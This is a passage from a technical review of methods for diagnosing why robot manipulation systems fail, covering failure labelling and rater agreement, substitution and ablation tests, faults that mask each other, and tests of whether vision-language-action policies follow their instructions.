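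The omission is reasonable for many benchmarks. Their policies learned by imitating people doing the intended task, so wrong objectives may be rare. The omission matters much more for robots trained with reinforcement learning, particularly when another network supplies the reward.

### Labels that led to the right repair

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* documents its labelling procedure the most carefully of these studies, and also tested whether the labels led to useful repairs. The robot's planner was a language model that gave short instructions to a VLA policy. The policy succeeded on 80 per cent of single-skill tasks, but the whole system completed 19 of 100 runs on longer household tasks in a simulator. The researchers labelled the other 81 runs in three steps.

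1. They compared the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state, and marked every missed grasp, missed placement, unsuitable base position, wrong target or skipped step as a candidate error.
2. They looked at the robot's next three attempts, each consisting of a new decision, an action and a new observation. If the robot completed the subtask within those attempts, or corrected the error later in the run, they dropped the candidate.
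3. They blamed the earliest remaining error that prevented the robot from completing the task. If the robot never picked up the object, a later failed placement counted as a grasping failure.

OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, diagnosed every failed run three times, and human reviewers checked its suggestions against the recordings. The reviewers could also see the simulator's record of each object's position. Engineers working with a physical robot rarely have such a record, so they will probably agree less often.

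Three reviewers independently sorted 30 randomly chosen failures into planning, navigation (including the position of the base) and manipulation, and agreed unanimously on 26. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. This statistic corrects for chance agreement, and is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The reported value can be reproduced if the other four cases were two-to-one splits. Pairs of reviewers then agreed 91 per cent of the time on average. With half of the cases in manipulation and about a quarter in each of the other groups, chance alone would produce 38 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.86.

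In a second test, reviewers used 11 narrower categories without knowing which version of the system had produced each run. They agreed unanimously on 24 of 30 runs, with a kappa of 0.79, and their majority label matched the original one in 27. Most disagreements were between closely related categories, such as a bad placement and an object dropped on the way. With 30 runs, these figures are rough, and the true rate of unanimous agreement in the first test could plausibly be from 70 to 95 per cent.

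Observers agree much less when the boundaries between categories are unclear. Domae and colleagues had three researchers sort 21 groups of published methods (not failures) in two ways. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 when they sorted by what each method shares between robots, but only 0.33 when they sorted by where work remains on the new robot. They mostly disagreed about whether that work lay in aligning the control interface or in handling physical contact. An engineer faces a similar doubt when deciding whether a robot fumbled a grasp because of a control fault or a contact fault.

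Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so the repairs are a more important test than agreement. The researchers left the VLA policy unchanged and added four repairs in turn. Skill cards gave the planner the steps of a similar demonstration, and a visual memory let it look up what it had seen earlier. Another checked whether the robot could reach the target and moved the base if it couldn't. The last corrected the gripper's position.

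| Repair added | Successes in 100 runs | Failures that became successes | Of these, labelled with the fault the repair targets | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | | | |
| Skill cards | 25 | 8 | 5 (planning) | 2 |
| Visual memory | 29 | 7 | 4 (planning) | 3 |
| Base adjustment | 40 | 15 | 11 (navigation) | 4 |
| Gripper adjustment | 47 | 10 | 9 (manipulation) | 3 |

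In 29 of the 40 runs that a repair turned from failure to success, the label had named the fault that the repair was meant to fix. This is good evidence that the labels tracked something real, but it isn't conclusive. Another 12 runs went from success to failure even though each run started from the same conditions as before, so some of the 40 successes may also be due to chance. Of the individual repairs, only the base adjustment improved success by clearly more than chance would explain.

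The total gain was much clearer. In new scenes with different starting positions, success rose from 18 to 49 per cent. It rose from 14 to 37 per cent on a second simulated benchmark, for which the researchers retrained the policy, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a physical robot. Other approaches can reach similar success rates without repairing the diagnosed faults. Xiaomi Robotics 1, the strongest single-network policy in the comparison, reached 45 per cent in the new scenes.

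The labels also need careful reading after a repair. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, although one of the repairs targeted them, because twelve runs that had originally failed at planning or navigation got far enough to fail at manipulation. A label for the earliest error doesn't show whether the later steps would have worked.

### Rules for labelling

The following rules combine the best features of these schemes with the causes in the first section's tables.

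1. Write down the symptom and the cause separately. "The mug fell 3 cm short of the shelf" is a symptom that anyone can record. "Perception error" is a conclusion, and it needs evidence such as a depth reading that differs from a measurement.
2. Give each failure one primary cause, the earliest error that the robot didn't recover from and that kept it from finishing the task. List any other causes as secondary, since they may be the next ones to appear after a repair.
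3. When the robot takes the wrong object, look for the first output that is wrong, and label the failure as perception, grounding or planning accordingly. If the arm was heading for the blue mug and caught the green one beside it, the robot had the right goal, and the fault is a motor error or a misjudged position. One wrong object isn't enough to label the objective as wrong.
4. Use "undetermined" whenever two or more causes fit the evidence, and name those causes. The ten mugs that landed 5 cm to the left belong here until someone moves the robot's base. So do most wrong-object failures of a VLA policy that gives no readable output. Choosing the likeliest cause instead hides the need for a test.
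5. Inspect some of the successes as well. A robot that passes a badly written test appears only there.
6. Have two people label at least 30 failures independently. Neither should see the other's labels, a model's suggestions or which version of the robot produced the run. Calculate kappa from these first labels, before the two discuss their disagreements, and keep the originals. If the same two categories keep getting confused, write a rule for choosing between them and label a fresh set of failures.

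## Finding the first step that went wrong

An engineer can settle many "undetermined" failures if each stage of the robot writes an output that a person can read. The engineer looks for the first output that the rest of the robot couldn't work with, checks it against a sensor that can reveal that kind of fault, then changes one thing and reruns the robot. Policies that turn images straight into movements have no such outputs and need different tests.

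### Walking the record forward

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) records the intermediate outputs of every action its robot carries out, and attributes a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. A vision-language model proposes the robot's next step, a video model generates clips of a human hand doing it, and the vision-language model picks the most plausible clip. Other software then estimates depth in that clip, tracks the object in three dimensions and converts its path into a gripper movement. If the depth estimate is distorted and the tracker then produces an unusable path, the failure counts as a depth estimation error, because a better tracker would have had the same bad input.

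"Unusable" is a more forgiving standard than "wrong", since every stage makes small errors. Suppose the gripper opens 2 cm wider than the mug, which leaves 1 cm to spare on each side. A position estimate that is 4 mm off is wrong but usable, so if the grasp fails, the engineer should look at a later stage. An estimate that is 3 cm off is unusable. For the mug task, the walk through the record looks like this:

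| Stage | What to read in the log | Usable if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The list of objects and their positions | The blue mug and the shelf are each within 1 cm of their measured positions | Perception error |
| Grounding | The object or place attached to each phrase | "The shelf" refers to the deep shelf | Grounding error |
| Planning | The list of steps | The steps, carried out perfectly, would leave the mug on the shelf | Planning error |
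| Movement | Commanded and measured positions, gripper force | The arm follows its commands and keeps hold of the mug | Motor error |

Checking the first row takes a tape measure as well as the log. If the camera places the shelf edge at 57 cm when it is really at 60 cm, every later entry in the log will be consistent with the wrong figure.

This rule applies to the stages within one action, whereas the reviewers in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* looked for the earliest unrecovered error over a whole task. An engineer can use both, first to find the action that made the task fail and then to find the stage that made the action fail.

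Fu and colleagues applied their rule to three multi-step tasks (stacking blocks, sorting them by colour and finding a hidden object), with ten trials per task.

| Module | Failure rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 3D object tracking | 20.0 |
| Depth estimation | 12.9 |
| Calibrating the hand in the video to real distances | 6.7 |
| Choosing and carrying out the grasp | 5.9 |
| Picking a clip | 1.2 |
| Checking the result | 1.2 |
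| Video generation, outlining objects and hands, planning a recovery | 0.0 |

These are separate failure rates for each module, so they don't add up to 100. Many of the failures didn't make the trial fail, because the robot could follow the hand in the video when it lost track of the object, or attempt a recovery. It completed 76.7 per cent of the trials. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weak point is measuring distances and positions rather than planning.

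The zero failure rate for video generation overstates its reliability. The robot discarded bad clips before moving, and a failure was counted only when a whole batch contained no feasible clip. On an assembly benchmark with irregular parts, only 17 of 64 clips were physically feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. A module's failure rate depends on the tasks and on the safeguards around it.

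### Which record can show which fault

Checking the record step by step won't find the first step that went wrong if the record lacks the evidence. A camera, for example, can't measure how hard a gripper squeezes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* tests how much each sensor reveals about the cause of a failure, using 2,200 simulated failures of each of three kinds. The researchers introduced every cause, so they know the right answers. They train a small classifier to name the cause from one sensor's record. Its accuracy on new runs is a lower limit on how accurately the cause can be identified from that record, since a better classifier might do better.

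A classifier can also score well for the wrong reason, so the researchers apply three checks. Accuracy must fall to chance when they scramble the cause labels. The classifier may lose no more than a quarter of its lead over chance on camera angles and scene appearances it hasn't seen. Training and test examples must come from different simulation runs, so that near-copies don't end up in both.

| Failure | Record | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest cause | Accuracy at unseen camera angles |
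|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not found | Camera | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Object slips from the grip | Camera (best classifier) | 0.545 | 0.347 | Passes the check |
| Object slips from the grip | Wrist force and gripper readings | 0.986 | 0.347 | Not applicable |
| Object can't be placed | Camera | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

A single camera frame taken before the robot moves is enough to diagnose most detection failures (0.912), because it already shows an obstruction, an empty table or dim light. Such a frame is almost useless for diagnosing a slipping grip (0.366), because none of the possible causes shows until the gripper makes contact. The force record can separate these causes. A heavy object pulls harder on the wrist, a weak grip produces low gripper force, and a slippery object slides even though both readings are normal.

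In placement failures, a precondition is unmet because the container is closed, full or out of reach. The classifier lost about two thirds of its lead over chance on these failures at new camera angles, although its score of 0.998 looks like the best in the table. It had learned where the container usually sits in the picture, and one of the causes moves the container. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish how well a camera reveals unmet preconditions. If the robot keeps a record of the scene, an engineer can check it, for instance to see whether plates already filled the shelf when the plan was made.

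Part of the contrast between cameras and force sensors comes from the simulator, whose images don't show weight, friction or grip force. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy mug. The researchers haven't yet repeated the audit on a physical robot.

Showing the video to a vision-language model and asking what went wrong is a poor substitute for choosing the right sensor. Six open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, picked from a list of possible causes. From camera frames alone, none of them did better on slipping grips than always guessing the most common cause (accuracy of 0.343 at best, against 0.400). When force readings, written as ten lines of text, replaced the frames, four of the six beat that baseline, with scores from 0.457 to 0.543. The test had only 35 runs, so the best score means 19 correct answers, against 14 for always guessing the most common cause. The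 models' stated confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. Larger commercial models may do better, but the study didn't include any.

How the record divides up a run also matters. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had an AI coding agent write robot programs in simulation and revise them twice after reading reports on its failed runs. The reports gave results for the whole episode, for each motion of the arm, or for each skill (a meaningful step such as locating or grasping a part). The table shows the revised programs' success rates, in per cent, on layouts the agent hadn't seen.

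| Report | Hanging a tool | Packing a syringe | Meshing gears | Inserting a USB-C plug | Routing a cable | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Per episode | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Per motion | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Per skill | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 | 52 |

In the tool task, the robot missed when it tried to hang up a wrench. When the agent got only one result per episode, it kept rewriting the final reach, but the miss came from an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Per-skill reports exposed the bad estimate because they included the values each step returned. Per-motion reports omitted the estimate because estimating a position doesn't move the arm.

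Packing the syringe is an exception. The problem is visible in the final state, with the syringe lying across the mouth of its container, and the agent did best with the simplest report. Gear meshing also went slightly better with a report for each motion. The success rates measure diagnosis and repair together, so they don't distinguish an agent that misdiagnosed the failure from one that found the right cause but fixed it badly.

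Chen and colleagues also varied how the reports described positions. Overall success was 30 per cent with coordinates in a fixed frame and 40 per cent with positions relative to the objects, although the two contain the same information. Labelling the parts that matter, such as the wrench's ring, raised it to 52 per cent. For the mug, "3 cm in front of the shelf edge" is therefore a more useful log entry than two sets of coordinates measured from the robot's base, at least when an AI agent reads the log.

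### Replacing parts with known-good versions

A log can suggest which step went wrong, but it can't show that a better output from that step would have prevented the failure. A *substitution test* checks this by replacing one part of the system with a known-good version and seeing whether the failure goes away. Ng calls this procedure *error analysis* in his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. His invented example is a face-recognition system with 85 per cent overall accuracy. It removes the background, finds the face, locates the eyes, nose and mouth, and then identifies the person. Ng replaces each part's output with the correct answer in turn, leaving the earlier replacements in place.

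| Part replaced with the correct answer | Accuracy (per cent) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | |
| Background removal | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Face detection | 91 | 5.9 |
| Finding the eyes | 95 | 4 |
| Finding the nose | 96 | 1 |
| Finding the mouth | 97 | 1 |
| Final decision | 100 | 3 |

Face and eye detection have the most room for improvement. Even perfect background removal would gain only a tenth of a point, so it isn't worth months of work.

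An engineer can do the same with the mug robot.

1. Run the unaltered robot 20 times, with the mugs, plates and lighting in the same state at the start of each run.
2. Measure the positions of the mug and the shelf, and enter them in place of the camera's estimates.
3. Enter which object is "the blue mug" and which surface is "the shelf", to rule out a grounding error.
4. Replace the robot's plan with a list of steps written by hand.
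5. Increase the gripper force or fit new pads. If the mug still falls, place it in the gripper by hand. If only this works, the problem is probably where or how the gripper takes hold rather than how hard it squeezes.

The order of the replacements matters because some of them cover more than one part. Placing the mug in the gripper by hand also removes the need to find it. A hand-written plan specifies which mug and shelf to use, and it replaces the robot's goal as well as its steps. If the robot tosses mugs because it was rewarded for height, a hand-written plan will stop the tossing, and the fault will look like a planning error. Telling a wrong goal from a planning error takes other tests, such as Ng's test for distinguishing a bad simulator, learning algorithm or cost function.

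Twenty runs are enough to detect only large effects. If a robot succeeds half the time, two batches of 20 runs under the same conditions will differ by four or more successes more than a quarter of the time. A rise from 8 to 12 successes after a replacement is therefore weak evidence that the replacement had an effect, while a rise from 8 to 19 is strong evidence.

Fu and colleagues ran a version of this test when they gave a correct list of subtasks to three of the systems they compared with their robot, so any remaining failures had to come from seeing or moving. Even with that list, the VLA policy π0.5 couldn't stack blocks more than two layers high, and NovaFlow, an earlier system that also works from generated video, succeeded with the third block in 70 per cent of trials but with the fourth in only 30.

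Removing parts or replacing them with worse ones, which Ng calls *ablative analysis*, shows how much each part contributes to current performance. When Fu and colleagues made their robot stop at the first failure instead of trying to recover, its success rate fell from 76.7 to 50.0 per cent. Yet they had blamed none of the full system's failures on recovery planning. Recovery planning matters a great deal but already works well, so an engineer who chose repairs by ablation might spend time improving the wrong part.

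### Two faults that hide each other

Substitution tests can mislead when a robot has two faults. Suppose the depth camera places the shelf 3 cm too near and the finger pads are worn smooth. An engineer runs 20 trials in each of four conditions.

| Replaced | Successes in 20 trials | Where the mug fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Halfway to the shelf |
| Shelf position | 0 | Halfway to the shelf |
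| Finger pads | 0 | Just in front of the shelf |
| Both | 20 | |

Correcting either the shelf position or the pads alone doesn't change the success count, because each fault is enough to break the mug. An engineer who corrects the shelf position first sees no gain, then sees a gain of 20 after correcting the pads, and wrongly blames the pads for everything. In the opposite order, the engineer would wrongly blame only the shelf position.

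The last column shows that the mug got as far as the shelf with new pads, so the pads were a real fault even though the success count stayed at zero. Recording how far each run gets takes little effort and often reveals the first of two faults.

A more thorough check is to replace every part, then put the robot's own parts back one at a time. In this example, the number of successes falls from 20 to 0 whichever part goes back, so both parts are faulty. With three suspect parts, this check takes four conditions (80 trials), while testing every combination takes eight (160 trials).

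The order of repairs also affects how much blame each fault gets when the faults cause failure only some of the time. Suppose the wrong shelf position ruins three out of four placements, and worn pads independently make the robot drop the mug in three out of four attempts. The robot then succeeds in 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent, of attempts. Repairing either fault raises this to 25 per cent, and repairing both raises it to 100. The first repair therefore seems to add 19 percentage points and the second 75, whichever fault is repaired first. But each repair multiplies the success rate by four in either order, so ratios give a fairer comparison when faults act independently. Ratios need a starting success rate well above zero, which may take more than 20 trials to measure.

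Two faults can cancel each other out. If the camera places everything 3 cm too far left and the arm errs 3 cm to the right, the mug lands in the right place. If an engineer then replaces the camera's estimate with the true position, the mug misses by 3 cm. When a replacement makes the robot perform worse, the engineer should look for a second fault that the first was compensating for, instead of putting the old part back.

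### Changing one setting at a time

Once an engineer knows which part failed, they need to find out what was wrong with it. A grasp, for instance, has a position, an angle and a force, and any of these could be wrong. One approach is to vary the settings of the failed action and see which of its preconditions breaks first.

In *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models*, Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer (2021) tested a diagnosis method on a robot that grasps drawer handles. The robot learned from experience which relations hold in successful grasps, such as that the gripper is not above the handle or too far in front of it.

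1. Take the gripper position that failed and generate up to a few hundred nearby positions at random.
2. Check which relations each of these positions violates.
3. If none of them violates any relation, widen the search and try again.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 50 times and keep the relations that turn up in more than 80 per cent of the repetitions.

The result is the precondition that the failed action violated or came closest to violating. A precondition that seems barely met could still be the cause, because the robot's estimate of the handle's position is imprecise and a grasp that seems barely low enough may be too high.

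The robot attempted 100 grasps at random positions, and 84 failed. The researchers labelled these failures by hand with 163 causes, since a gripper can be both too far away and too low. With suitable settings, the method found most of the causes, along with about 20 false ones. Widening the initial search produced more false causes. In a further test, the researchers moved failed grasps away from the diagnosed violation, then trained a new model of successful grasps on these corrections and the original failures. The robot then succeeded in 37 of 60 attempts with small corrections and 22 of 60 with larger ones.

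The method can find only faults that someone has included in its list of relations. An earlier version had no relation for "too far in front", so it couldn't diagnose the most common failure in this test. Mitrevski and colleagues also assume that each relation depends on a single setting. The method can't diagnose a misjudged force, and it can't detect a wrong objective because it assumes that grasping this handle was the right goal.

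*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) uses a statistical model to find the setting at fault. The model learns from successful runs how an action's settings vary together. It then estimates what would happen if the robot forced one setting to a particular value, which differs from observing that value because settings often change together. When a proposed action fails its safety test, the method identifies the setting whose value is least plausible under the model and recommends a better range for it.

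In a simulated task with five settings, carrying a milk carton to a table, this reduced failed attempts by 10.3 per cent compared with drawing new settings at random from the planning model. When the researchers deliberately made the planning model worse, the reduction was 37 per cent. The method therefore helps most when the robot's first guesses are poor. It also recognises actions unlike anything in its training data and makes no recommendation for them.

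A simulator allows a cleaner comparison because it can restore the same situation and change one thing. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this to produce failures with known causes. They take a successful run, save the simulator's state just before one step, introduce a single fault and replay the step. The faults cover navigation, reach, grasp pose, timing, the state of a hinged or sliding part, a missing prerequisite and the choice of target. Because everything before the step is identical, any difference in the result comes from the fault. An engineer can diagnose a failure in a similar way, by saving the state before the failed step and correcting one setting in each replay.

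Pan and colleagues describe each cause in terms an observer could see, such as the gripper closing above the object, instead of as a hidden number in the simulator. They use these examples to train a model that explains failures and suggests the next step. In a separate test, they gave three existing models feedback after failed household tasks. Telling the models again that the step had failed helped little. Naming the cause raised success from 0.22 to 0.28 for one model, 0.20 to 0.27 for another, and 0.20 to 0.24 for the third.

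Pan and colleagues discard failures from the training data if the cause isn't visible in the evidence or the robot can't recover. Each remaining example has one introduced cause, so none has a robot whose camera and finger pads are both faulty.

### Telling a bad grasp from a bad plan

A bad grasp can cause a failure that appears much later. If a robot picks up a stick by the end it needs for pushing a cube, the push will fail however well the arm moves, and a person watching may blame the push. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of failure: grasping the wrong part of the object, slipping, and poor planning or control after the grasp.

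They first set aside grasps that clearly use the wrong part of the object or block the rest of the task. For the others, they keep the grasp the same and run the rest of the task several times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. If at least 80 per cent of the runs succeed, the grasp is evidently good enough, and they attribute the occasional failure to a later step. If at most 20 per cent succeed and the object slips or drops, they attribute the failure to the grasp. They discard anything in between or split the label between the causes. In the mug task, if 17 of 20 runs with the same grasp succeeded, they would attribute the three failures to later steps. Two successes with repeated drops would suggest a slipping grip, and 11 successes would leave the cause undetermined.

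A high success rate shows that the grasp can work, but a low one is weaker evidence against it, because the policy may fail after any grasp, perhaps by swinging the arm too fast and shaking the mug loose. Trying several other grasps with the same policy would help distinguish a bad grasp from a bad policy. If the mug stays in the gripper with some of them, the original grasp was probably at fault.

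Strict thresholds also led to better repairs. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the trained robot succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent when the researchers set both thresholds at 0.45 and forced every case into a category. The researchers claim only that the labels are reliable enough to decide which part of the robot to retrain, not that they identify true causes.

To test whether this matters, Xu and colleagues retrained robots on eight simulated tasks, using two reinforcement-learning methods (PPO and SAC), two imitation methods (behaviour cloning and diffusion policy) and π0.5. The table shows the average change in success at the end of the task, in percentage points.

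| Learning method | Only the part after the grasp updated | Only the grasp updated | Both updated, no diagnosis | Both updated, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −28.1 | −38.7 | −6.0 | +31.5 |
| SAC | −54.6 | −54.5 | −8.1 | +7.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | −9.4 | −9.9 | +23.9 | +54.1 |
| Diffusion policy | +8.9 | −4.7 | +18.2 | +25.7 |
| π0.5 | −25.2 | −45.9 | +5.6 | +19.5 |

Updating only one side made the robot worse in nine of ten cases. Misplaced blame may not be the only reason, since a policy trained with one set of grasps can fail when the grasps change, even to better ones. The last two columns are the fairest test of diagnosis because both sides were updated in each. In that comparison, diagnosis improved the result for all five methods.

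On a physical arm, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 11.2 to 76.8 per cent, with 50 trials per task. This comparison is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the improved robot also had a separate system for choosing grasps, which the original π0.5 policy lacked.

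## Telling a misread instruction from a poor movement in end-to-end policies

The substitution tests described so far work by replacing a part, but a VLA policy is a single network. An engineer can fit new finger pads, but usually can't give the network a correct object position or plan. The engineer can still change the instruction or the scene. The object the robot then reaches for shows which goal it is pursuing, and how well it handles that object shows whether it can carry out the movement.

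### Counting attempts and successes separately

Most benchmarks report only a success rate, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task, which counts misread instructions and poor movements alike as failures. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use both the success rate and an *attempt rate*, which they call the grounding rate. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. They also count how often the robot goes for the object it learned to handle in that scene.

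In one experiment, π0.5 controlled a robot arm in front of cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. The cans have the same shape, so one grasp works for all three. The researchers had trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of picking up the Coke and one each for the Sprite and the Fanta. When told to pick up the Fanta, the robot reached for it in 9 of 10 trials and picked it up in 6. In the other trial, it picked up the Coke.

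The success rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate among attempts, here 9/10 × 6/9 = 6/10. If the robot always chose the Fanta but gripped no better, it would succeed about 6.7 times in 10. If it gripped perfectly but still took the Coke once, it would succeed 9 times. The engineer should work on the grasp first, because fixing it could gain more and because the robot also failed in 2 of 10 trials with the Coke, its most practised can.

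The same policy failed for other reasons in other scenes. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

| Instruction | Went for the named object | Succeeded with it | Went for another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Fanta | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the mustard | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 | 1 | 8 |

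The robot succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with the mustard and 3 of 10 with the right-hand cup. It fumbled the mustard three times but never fumbled the right-hand cup, and its seven failures there came from going for the wrong cup. It had practised picking up the middle of three identical cups, and it succeeded in all 15 trials where it wrongly took that one, so more practice at grasping cups would not help. Ten trials give only a rough attempt rate, since 9 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 60 to 98 per cent, but that is enough to distinguish the Fanta from the left-hand cup.

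Fang and colleagues then tested four policies on scenes from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, but asked for something other than the task the policies had learned in each scene. They ran each of the 50 new tasks 50 times. The table gives average rates in per cent.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
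|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

All four policies mostly did the task they had practised in the scene, but choosing the wrong object explains only some of their failures. π0.5 completed the task in 93 per cent of the runs in which it touched the usual object, but in only 43 per cent of those in which it touched the named one. Some of that gap may arise because the score counts brushing against an object as an attempt. In one group of tasks, π0's touch rates for the named and the usual object add up to 108 per cent, so in some runs it touched both. On a physical robot, an engineer can avoid this problem by recording the first object the gripper closes on.

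### Changing the instruction and the scene

The engineer should start every trial in a comparison with the robot and objects in the same positions, and run the original instruction as a control. The changes below test which goal the robot pursues, not whether it follows advice on how to move.

The most informative change to the instruction is to name a different object that the robot can see and reach. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this in ten LIBERO scenes of six objects each. They tested two VLA policies and two *world-action models*, which learn to predict future camera images along with actions. The robots went for the newly named object in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent of runs and for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent. On a physical arm, π0.5 went for the new object in 10.8 per cent of runs, and GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA, in 4.2 per cent.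 They picked up the original object in 74.2 and 90.8 per cent of runs respectively, so poor movement can't explain the result.

Swapping the positions of two objects while keeping the instruction the same tests whether the robot tracks an object or returns to a remembered place. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the arm often headed for an object's old position after the object had been moved. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, and π0.5 at about 0.4. In *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 still succeeded in 17 to 38 per cent of runs in three of LIBERO's four task groups after objects changed places, but in at most 1 per cent in every group when the instruction named a different object. It could sometimes find an object that had moved, but a new instruction hardly ever changed which object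 it chose.

These success rates can also mislead, because a policy can follow the instruction and still fail the task. Xu and Zhu's team trained a policy to link images with movements before introducing any language. The better of its two versions beat π0.5 on average, but did worse in one group of tasks after objects had changed places (10 per cent against 38). The team reports that in most of these cases the policy followed the instruction but may then have failed to avoid an obstacle. An engineer who saw only the score might have tried to fix the problem by collecting more varied instructions.

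Next, the engineer can reword the instruction without changing its meaning. This test is hard to interpret unless the robot has already passed the name swap, because a policy that ignores the instruction will also cope with any rewording. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues report severe sensitivity to small changes of wording, but in their results they describe apparent stability, which they attribute to overfitting. In Xu and Zhu's tests on a physical arm, neither their policy nor π0.5 was much affected by unfamiliar verbs and nouns or by objects exchanged between two tasks. Xu and Zhu had trained both on demonstrations with varied instructions and layouts, which may be why π0.5 followed swaps that it mostly ignored in Jiang and colleagues' scenes.

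Combining two familiar tasks in one instruction is a harder test. Xu and Zhu's team asked a robot running π0.5 to put a tea bag in a box and close it, then put a pepper on a plate. The robot kept trying to put every object in the box. Since π0.5 had done well on each task separately, this looks more like a planning error than a grounding error.

Some rewordings affect certain instructions much more than others. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three world-action models in simulation, asking for the same placement in two ways. For example, they asked the models to move the mustard so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" or so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". The second kind of wording lowered the rate of stable placements by 12.2 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 8.6 to 15.4). In the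 mustard task, successes fell from 20 of 24 to 2 of 24.

The effect was reversed for one task. A model called Cosmos3 Nano never got a cube behind a bowl when the instruction described the cube's position, but did so in 7 of 8 runs when the instruction described the bowl's position. In at least one of those seven, the robot had moved the bowl instead of the cube. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked only where the objects ended up relative to each other. For spatial instructions, the engineer needs to record which object moved.

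The third change is to replace the instruction with nonsense or leave it out. Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the string "fdsgfdsgsd" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket. The arm followed almost the same path and picked up the salad dressing. Fang and colleagues removed the instruction altogether and measured success at the original LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | With the instruction (per cent) | Without it (per cent) | Without it, where all ten tasks share a scene (per cent) |
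|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

The scenes in the last column don't reveal which task to do. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score 10 per cent there. In the other scenes, π0.5 and especially OpenVLA-OFT could often infer the task from the picture alone, so success at a familiar task is weak evidence that a robot understood the instruction. But the drop in success without an instruction shows that the policies don't ignore language completely. Jiang and colleagues found the same when they used unrelated sentences as instructions, which cut π0.5's success from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent in scenes that differ in their objects, and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent where all the tasks share a scene.

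Finally, the engineer can remove an object. When Zhou and colleagues took away the salad dressing, the arm reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air. Someone labelling the video might call this a missed grasp, but the robot was repeating a learned movement without checking that the bottle was there. They report individual examples from their tests with nonsense text and missing objects, not counts, so the tests show that this can happen but not how often.

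Removing the usual object and leaving the named one in place can show whether the usual object is distracting the robot. When Fang and colleagues did this, the average attempt rate of three policies rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent and their success rate from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. The robots could do more of the requested tasks than they had before, but the usual object had drawn them away. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the named object in only 31.9 per cent of runs, so removing the usual object doesn't always help.

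### Reading the instructed object from inside the network

A robot that goes for the wrong object may have failed to register the name, or may have registered it without acting on it. Jiang and colleagues looked for the name inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They built their probes as follows:

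1. Give the policy each of 60 combinations of ten scenes and six named objects per scene, keeping the picture the same within a scene.
2. At each layer, take the numbers with which the network represents the words of the instruction, and average them.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the named object from a weighted sum of these averages, leaving the policy unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on combinations that it did not see during fitting.

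The probes identified the right object among ten almost every time, both before and after the researchers trained the policies on the robot tasks, so that training had not erased the object's name. This is limited evidence that the policies understood the instructions, because the instructions differed only in the object's name and the probes read the network at the words themselves. The results show that the name survived, but not that the network connected it with the right bottle on the table. Jiang and colleagues also caution that a policy need not use information that a probe can recover.

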